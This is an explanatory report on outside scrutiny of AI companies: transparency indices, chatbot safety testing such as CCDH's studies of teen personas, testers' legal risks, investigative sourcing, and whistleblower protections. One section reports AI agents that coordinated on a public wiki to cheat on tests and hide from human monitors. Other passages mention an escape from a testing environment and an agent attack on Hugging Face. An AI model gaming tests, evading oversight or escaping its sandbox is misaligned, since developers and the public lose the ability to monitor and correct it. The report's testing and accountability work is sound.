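The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the longer record of the two. The ten companies scored in October 2023 averaged 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40.69 in December 2025. That third edition appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition in October 2026.

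The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, as they had in 2023. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the 21-point rise. The new information ranged from substantial disclosures, such as how much computing power a company had used in training, to simple clarifications that a question didn't apply because, for example, the company used no human labour to create training data.

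For 2025 the researchers also changed the indicators, keeping only nine as they were, revising 36 and adding 55. Some became stricter, so a company that used to get a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation" now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other points became easier to earn. For example, a company can now get one by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it.

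The 2025 edition also added four companies. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek scored 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. That figure is still not directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, which includes several companies that the researchers did not score again.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to write them in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five.

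The 17-point fall in the average score between 2024 and 2025 doesn't reliably measure a change in companies' transparency, because the questions also changed. Answers to questions asked in both years are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A rater who has to change the questions could score one year with both the old and new versions to show how much of the difference comes from the questions.

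The index also illustrates that disclosure can have little to do with safety. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, partly for publishing figures such as its training costs and water use. Anthropic scored about half as much, but that difference is not evidence that IBM's model is safer.

### Whether scores change conduct

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said he hoped the first edition's ranking would motivate companies to become more transparent. The best-known test of whether publishing such results changes companies' behavior is older and concerns facial analysis. In 2018, *Gender Shades* named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, whose software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned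 men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test a few months later and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
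| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their software, and all three had improved. The other two had error rates similar to those the named companies had before the first study.

The study's design can't establish that naming a company makes it fix its product, though that may well be true. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those two might also have been improving, from a worse start. There were only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so a company might have tuned its software to that kind of image. A lower error rate also doesn't mean that anyone used the software more responsibly.

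Even if naming the companies did cause the improvement, *Gender Shades* gave them one measurable defect to fix. FLI asks for much more in its AI Safety Index and has had less success. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By the 2026 edition only Anthropic had, though Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details or related policies. FLI also asked xAI to strengthen its draft safety framework. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, but the graders found that it still didn't specify who could make decisions. Meta ran more risk evaluations, as FLI had suggested. Z.ai and DeepSeek still had no safety framework. FLI asked every company for a concrete plan to control the human-level or superhuman AI it hopes to build, but in 2026 the graders found no explicit safety strategy even at the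 top three companies.

A practice that FLI had praised seems to have lapsed. In 2025, FLI credited Anthropic with running the only trials with human participants to test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. In 2026, it reported that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it assessed.

Companies may also have had other reasons for the changes they did make. SB 53, which protects some employees who report violations, took effect between the two summer editions and could have prompted Anthropic to publish its policy. OpenAI had published its own only after journalists exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions, and pointed out that more companies now answer it. But he has an interest in the survey's success, and a company can answer it without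 changing anything else.

There is better evidence that an index can change what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues had found almost nothing public about how most companies protected their model weights. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their thirteen companies disclosed such measures, and reported that their index had prompted some of these disclosures. The two studies covered different companies, but the researchers could observe the new disclosures directly. The effect may not last, because many companies declined to take part in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that all five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, ranked in the middle. They suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one.

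An index can also work by informing campaigners. In a 2024 study described by Wang and colleagues, Kogen examined the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. She read internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. She found that the index had helped social movements by giving them information that was easy to understand, newsworthy and adaptable to their own campaigns.

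## Testing released models without the developer's permission

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did not need permission from IBM or Microsoft to test the companies' face classifiers for *Gender Shades*, because the software was already on sale. Advocacy groups test chatbots in the same way, but chatbots are harder to test because they can answer the same question differently each time. People may also disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, whereas a face classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

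### Designing the test

The group has to define the harm narrowly before it sees any answers. It could use "gives specific advice on extreme dieting to a user who has said she is 13" rather than "unsafe for teenagers," which is too vague. It should also decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as an answer that opens with a warning and then gives the advice anyway.

The prompts should resemble what the people at risk would type. A tester can make almost any chatbot fail with sufficiently contrived prompts, and the company will reply that no customer behaves like that. Testers should also choose all the prompts before they start, since someone who improvises tends to keep pushing until something goes wrong. It helps to include some harmless questions on the same subjects. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless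 to a teenager looking for help.

The group records the date, the country, the age on the account, the model version and whether the chatbot can remember earlier conversations for every run. It also has to choose between the consumer app and the *API*, the interface through which other software sends prompts to a model. The API makes it easy to repeat a prompt thousands of times, but the app may have extra safeguards. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief 2026* (2026), which covers its audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, treats the app and the API as separate systems, even when they share a model.

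At least two people should then grade each answer, without knowing which company's chatbot wrote it or how the others graded it. Graders can sometimes recognise a chatbot by its style, but blinding still makes it harder for them to punish a company they already dislike. The group should publish how often the graders agreed.

Groups need full transcripts or screen recordings of their tests, because the company may fix the flaw the next day, and nobody could then reproduce it. Since publishing these records in full could help people who want to do harm, a group can redact the public version and show the complete one to journalists, regulators and the company.

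The group should tell the company about its findings before publishing them, but after saving its evidence. If the flaw is dangerous, the company needs time to fix it. The group can also hold back some of its prompts for a later retest, to see whether the company fixed the underlying problem or just blocked the examples it was shown.

### How many runs a failure rate needs

If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of *n* independent answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

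1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin is widest when the failure rate is 50%.

| Answers graded | Margin of error at a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 percentage points |
| 100 | ±10 |
| 400 | ±5 |
| 1,200 | ±3 |
| 10,000 | ±1 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. A few hundred answers are enough to show that a chatbot fails about half the time, but not to rank two chatbots whose failure rates are three percentage points apart.

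The formula doesn't work for very rare failures. If a tester sees no failures in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so the tester needs about 300 answers without a failure to support a claim that a chatbot fails less than 1% of the time.

### ChatGPT and three invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that began with research on social media, now also tests chatbots. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, the researchers used 20 prompts for each persona and talked to the chatbot for up to two hours per account. They then sent each prompt through the API 20 times, which gave 1,200 responses.

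CCDH classified 638 of the responses (53%) as harmful. Altiorem's *Fake friend* reports a rate of 66% for eating disorders, the highest of the three topics. Vilcarino's *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (2025) reports that 47% of the harmful responses also led to a follow-up, such as an offer of more personalised material.

The formula gives a margin of about three points for the 53%, but it treats the 1,200 responses as independent, when they came from only 60 prompts. If ChatGPT had given the same kind of answer all 20 times it was given a prompt, CCDH would in effect have had 60 results, and the margin would be about 13 points. The three-point margin is reasonable for these 60 prompts, but for other prompts of the same kind the margin is somewhere between three and 13 points. With either margin, 53% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT harms real teenagers, because CCDH wrote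 the prompts to probe severe risks and did not sample them from teenagers' conversations.

The percentage also depends on what the graders counted as harmful. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. They reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, published by PBS, that ChatGPT typically warned the user about risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. Counting such an answer as harmful seems right, since a vulnerable 13-year-old can skip the warning. But a grader who gave credit for warnings would report a much lower figure from the same transcripts.

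A more serious weakness is that the 1,200 responses came from the model through the API, not through the teenagers' accounts, so they may not reflect safeguards that the app would have added. The recorded conversations did test the app, but with only three personas. CCDH can therefore show that the app gave dangerous advice to users registered as 13, but the 53% is not a failure rate for the app.

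OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was still refining how ChatGPT identifies and responds to sensitive situations. It did not directly address the findings.

### A retest and a wider comparison

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the same month as CCDH's report and said the new model was safer. CCDH put the questions to GPT-5. According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU child-safety programme, GPT-5 gave harmful responses 53% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

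That 43% is hard to reconcile with the original report, in which the older ChatGPT also scored 53%. By that figure, the new model was no worse than the old one. The follow-up figures don't match either. According to the slides, GPT-4 offered follow-ups in 9% of responses, but in *Fake Friend* harmful responses with follow-ups already made up 25% of the total. CCDH may have used different prompts or a different definition. Whatever the reason, the ten-point rise is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous. To distinguish a gap of that size from chance, CCDH would need about 190 independent answers from each model. The change in follow-ups, from 9% to 99%, is far too big to be chance, and it matters because a chatbot that always offers to continue may keep a distressed teenager talking. According to notes from Better Internet for Kids, CCDH also plans to test ChatGPT 6. CCDH could avoid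 conflicting baselines by running the old and new models side by side, with the same graders.

In 2026 CCDH published *Killer Apps*, for which it and CNN tested whether ten chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the study used two teenage accounts and 18 scenarios, and covered 720 responses. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots helped in about three-quarters of cases on average and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight of the ten helped more than half the time, and only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in most cases.

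Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in "scope and statistical rigor". This criticism is reasonable where chatbots scored close together. If CCDH divided the responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, which means a margin of error of nearly 12 points at a 50% failure rate. A chatbot that helped 55% of the time might therefore have a true rate below 50%. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every test, so the margin does not change the result for them.

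The result for Snapchat's My AI is a good reason to test products as well as models. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet it refused most requests while ChatGPT helped with most. Snapchat may have added safeguards or used a different OpenAI model, but outside testers can't tell which.

Some of the companies gave more specific replies than OpenAI had given to the earlier study. Meta told AFP that it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*. Google said that the researchers had tested an older model that its product no longer used, according to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Google may well be right, because CCDH and CNN ran the tests in December, months before they published. But people were presumably using the older model in December, and only a new test could show whether its replacement is safer.

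### What testers cannot see from outside

Researchers call this kind of testing *black-box* because the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system and works whatever its internal design. The paper also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but this is too strong if the tester uses the API and the public uses the app, because the two may behave differently.

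In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model and read its outputs. With *white-box* access to the model's weights and internal workings, auditors can search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing at prompts. They can also retrain the model slightly to check whether it lacks a dangerous ability or just usually refuses to use it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. Their argument is compatible with the view that black-box access is necessary.

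Advocacy groups can do some white-box testing without permission when a developer releases its model's weights, as DeepSeek and Mistral have. For closed models, they have to negotiate access to the model's internals with the developer.

Even a very good product test can't cover some subjects. A chatbot that recites a passage from a book was probably trained on that passage, but this reveals little about the rest of its training data. Outsiders also can't see unreleased models or how developers use models internally, so questioning ChatGPT would not have revealed the 2026 breakout from OpenAI's testing environment.

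### Terms of service and computer-access law

A realistic test often breaks the company's rules. For example, OpenAI requires ChatGPT users under 18 to have a parent's consent, although CCDH found that ChatGPT doesn't verify age or consent. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old gives false information, and may also ask for prohibited content in many of the prompts. The most likely consequence is a ban, which the company can impose without going to court, so it is safer for testers to keep their transcripts outside the account.

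The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer access, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access permitted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. That makes it hard to treat asking a chatbot a question its developer forbids as hacking. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier, because the company has explicitly withdrawn permission. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but testing whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice may not count.

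CCDH has already faced such a suit over its work on social media. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued after CCDH used *scraping*, the automated collection of data, for research that criticised X for leaving disinformation online. X Corp. claimed that CCDH had breached its terms of service, and MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit* reports that it also accused CCDH of violating an anti-hacking law.

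In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer threw out the complaint under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants quickly end lawsuits that target speech on public issues. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote. X appealed. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X argued that its case was really about unlawful access to its data, and that CCDH was engaged in activism, not newsgathering.

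The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 30 September 2026, and the appeal was still pending in early October. The judges seemed sceptical of X's arguments. One judge questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that it could hold nonprofits liable for publishing true information (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*).

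The appeal matters more than the 2024 decision because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, although EFF, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in court, says the decision "sets precedent". Most leading US developers are based within the Ninth Circuit. If that court holds that a company cannot recover losses caused by accurate criticism, chatbot testers could use the same argument against a developer. A narrower ruling about scraping would help them less, since they get their evidence by asking chatbots questions.

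CCDH was still defending the case two and a half years after it was dismissed, so even a victory would have been slow. In September 2026, a US judge dismissed a challenge by CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, to the Trump administration's power to detain and deport him, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026).

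### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Many software companies promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that AI developers make a similar promise, called a *legal safe harbour*, to researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules. It also proposes a *technical safe harbour*, which would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because they can't test a model they have lost access to, even if the developer has promised not to sue.

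Anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. To address this, Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers beforehand, or offer a fair appeal after a ban. Vetting favours people with academic connections, which many watchdogs lack.

Developers have only partly adopted the proposal. Several already protected conventional security research in 2024. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. The exact scope was still unclear, and research by an advocacy group posing as teenagers might not count as academic.

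*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. The central body would be useful for a study like *Killer Apps*, where most of the chatbots failed in much the same way. Existing bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, are a limited substitute because the company decides which flaws count and may require confidentiality.

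## Building a case from insiders, records and public traces

A product test can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not who approved its release or what they knew at the time. To find that out, an investigator needs evidence the company did not offer. Most of it comes from public records, current and former employees, and traces that the company's staff or software left on other people's systems.

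### Reading the records

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents they would never publish, so court files are a good place to start. But the documents in a file vary greatly in their strength as evidence. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A sworn statement is stronger, because lying in one is a crime. An internal email attached as an exhibit is often stronger still, because its author usually wrote it before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. "According to court documents" could refer to any of these, so the investigator should specify which.

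Insiders sometimes speak on the record. Fortune reports that twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and that several of them then signed an open letter to California's attorney general about OpenAI's for-profit plans. Because they gave their names, anyone can check when they worked there and what they might have seen. However, a brief like theirs is an argument, and the people who submit it are not cross-examined.

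US nonprofits file an annual tax return, Form 990, which the public can read. It lists directors, top salaries and certain deals with insiders, but it often appears a year or more after the events. Super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. If the donor is a nonprofit, the original source of the money may remain unknown, because most nonprofits don't have to name their own donors.

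Records can expose even someone who is trying to hide. In spring 2026 a super PAC called Lead Left began spending heavily in Democratic primaries, using a mailbox at a Staples shop in Tallahassee as its address. Popular Information's *A GOP dirty tricks operation, exposed* compared that address with those of about 48,500 political committees that had filed since 2016. Only two others had used it, and both had links to a firm founded by a Republican operative, Caleb Crosby. The match is hard to put down to chance because so few committees shared the address. Lead Left had to name its donors in June, and IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) reports that a Republican group had given it more than $3 million. The disclosure confirmed that Republican money was behind the PAC, but not that Crosby was involved.

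### Handling sources and leaked documents

Investigators usually require two independent sources for every important claim. Two employees who heard the same story from the same manager count as one source, so they have to ask each person how they know. A description of a meeting has to come from someone who was there, though people who heard about it afterwards can suggest whom to ask next.

Vague testimony is hard to corroborate. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Newton complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signers offered few details. They blamed confidentiality agreements, which may be a fair excuse. Even so, an investigator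 can't check a warning that names no event but can still use it as a lead.

To verify a leaked document, the investigator should ask how the source got it, compare its names and dates with known facts, and show the relevant part to someone else who would have seen the original. An authentic document can still mislead if it is a draft or if the source left out a reply to it.

To protect a source, an investigator should keep even the first conversation off company devices and accounts. The two should agree on what the investigator may quote and how to describe the source. The investigator should also work out how many people knew each fact, because leaving out a name does little to protect someone who was one of three people at a meeting. Publishing a leaked file in full can also identify the source, because the company may have given each recipient a slightly different copy. Investigators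 shouldn't promise absolute secrecy, because a court may order them to hand over their notes, and companies have sent subpoenas to nonprofits. A source who is thinking of copying documents should talk to a lawyer first.

The company then gets a chance to reply to each specific allegation, with enough time to check it. Its reply can become evidence, as Google's answers about Deep Think did. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published by the newsletter Obsolete, started from a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI's head of preparedness mentioned that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. When Obsolete asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson disclosed that the company had also reorganised its safety work under a single advisory group. Questions to the company must not identify the source, so it is safest to base them on facts that many people could have supplied.

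### The OpenAI Files and a tax complaint

The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project built *The OpenAI Files* mostly from already public material. *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025) reports over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, writes that the sources include legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and that much of the information had appeared before.

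The groups alleged that OpenAI had silenced critics with restrictive agreements and threats to their equity, broken safety commitments and put product launches ahead of responsible development. They also alleged that some board members overseeing the planned restructuring had potential conflicts of interest. They warned that the restructuring could remove the caps on investors' profits and move control from the nonprofit board to a company with duties to shareholders. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that the nonprofit would stay in control, so the warning about control depended on how much the nonprofit would have in practice.

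The main contribution was to gather scattered evidence so that a regulator could read it in one sitting. Compiling the evidence doesn't make it stronger, though. For example, the remarks by former OpenAI executives that Nolan quotes come largely from an article and a book by one journalist, Karen Hao. An investigator would have to trace each remark to whoever heard it before counting the remarks as separate confirmations. Jan Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" is easier to verify, since he posted it himself, but he had left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic.

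The press release also used harsher language than a careful investigator would. In it, Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "repeatedly lied to board members". To show that someone lied, an investigator needs evidence that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so readers of that story had no specific rebuttal to weigh.

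The Midas Project has also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which can penalise insiders who profit improperly from a nonprofit, or revoke the nonprofit's tax exemption. Anyone can file such a complaint at little cost. It gives evidence to an agency that can demand more, but it is only an allegation. Tax law keeps IRS inquiries confidential, so, as with SB 53, a complainant may never learn the outcome.

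### Anonymous accounts and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors.

In May 2026, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. A week later, the reporter Taylor Lorenz wrote in WIRED that a marketing agency had offered her money to spread Build American AI's message about the dangers of Chinese AI. Obsolete recounts both episodes.

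Lorenz and Johnston then worked together on *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends to be someone else. The article linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "Jonathan Doomer" posed as one of those people, used violent language and posted a picture of an assault rifle.

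| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI and the AI "journalists" | Leading the Future admitted that a vendor had used the platform | Firm, but who knew about it is disputed |
| Build American AI and paid influencers | The agency made the offer to Lorenz herself | Firm |
| The two X accounts and each other | They began posting about AI on the same day and argued with each other | Fairly strong |
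| The X accounts and Build American AI | One appeared ten days after the group filed its incorporation papers, and turned to AI around the time the group began campaigning | Weak if it rests on timing alone |
| Leading the Future and OpenAI | Brockman gave $25 million, and another executive, Chris Lehane, helped set it up | Firm for the executives, disputed for the company |

People open a vast number of X accounts in any ten-day period, so the first coincidence proves little. The same-day switch is much better evidence that one person or team ran both accounts, but whoever ran them could have been a prankster. An invoice, or an admission from someone who ran the accounts, would connect them to Build American AI much more firmly. Such a serious accusation also needs strong evidence. Figures associated with the super PAC had blamed similar rhetoric for attacks on Altman.

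Leading the Future said that it had not known about the "journalists" platform and had ended its relationship with the vendor. That statement doesn't address the X accounts, so it is not a denial of the later report. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding or other support. According to Obsolete, Build American AI's executive director nonetheless called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI again denied it. The director may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. Lehane says he is not involved in the super PAC's daily decisions.

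At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Brockman would not give the second $25 million he and his wife had promised. Lorenz and Johnston's report may have added to the pressure on him, but there is no evidence that it caused the decision. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributes the decision to a broad backlash. Democratic campaign staff had urged their party to refuse the super PAC's money, and OpenAI employees had donated more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. Brockman had told colleagues in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to donate more.

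Another investigation of the same network, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), used public ad archives to examine more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Google's archive names the advertiser behind a political ad, so investigators don't have to guess who is responsible, and their findings are much harder to dispute than those based on timing.

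### Agents that outsiders found first

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, searched the internet for AI agents acting without permission. On DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, they found more than 15,000 publicly visible edits by agents that were using its pages as a message board. The agents shared ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors.

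Identifying whose agents they were was harder. About half had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone can choose a username. According to *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, NDTV's copy of the original Reuters story, server records linked much of the activity to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to OpenAI. No single clue would have been enough, but together they made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published.

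Insiders provided information that the wiki could not. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet, and four described resistance to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. In a later statement, it did not say when it had learned of the incident.

OpenAI also complained that it could not respond meaningfully because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report. Outsiders have good reason to keep an unpublished report from its subject, but the subject needs enough detail to answer. One compromise is to send the subject every factual claim and the evidence for it, and keep the rest private.

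Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, soon joined the search and had his own AI agent look for the odd names and phrases the wiki agents had reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this was unconfirmed, and the volunteers couldn't connect most of the sites to any company. Searching for reused phrases is a good way to find candidate sites, but a copycat could use the same phrases.

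OpenAI responded to the wiki story by promising a framework for disclosing such incidents, and in mid-September it used the framework to disclose six more, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers can claim some credit for that, although OpenAI was already under pressure over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Nolan reports that no US law required disclosure. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

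Public traces show what agents did but rarely why they did it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep the records needed to explain an incident and give them to investigators on request. One useful record is the agent's written reasoning, which outsiders looking at a wiki can't see.

### What the law protects

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to forbid it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates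 to anyone who reports through it.

SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues who have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist, a watchdog or an outside evaluator, and it doesn't cover contractors. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees but also mainly protects reports made to government or within the company.

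New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not appear to have its own whistleblower section. The state's general labour law protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about lawbreaking or a serious public danger.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff, and it can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It is uncertain how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

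Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, in May 2025. It would bar retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law, and would stop companies from making them waive that protection. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Existing federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, which is a safer first step for a source than sending files to an advocacy group.

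### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which had examined the attack while on site.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and gave their own accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside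 safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied sharing any. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reported in CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's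 recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not specified what information it says the three mishandled or which rules it says they broke. It may have legal reasons for withholding these details, but outsiders can't check its account without them. The researchers' accounts also have gaps. Wang explains why she had access to the inbox, but not whether she opened it after the recruiting work ended or, if she did, why. If the three described their exit conversations accurately, contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason for two of the dismissals. That is consistent with either a real breach of confidentiality or a pretext. Written reasons for the dismissals, the policies in force at the time and the messages in question would help show which it was.

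The dispute can frighten sources whichever side is right. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and may avoid them all. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz called those rules "a key early test". He sides with the researchers, and recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, also claimed that the stated reason was a pretext.

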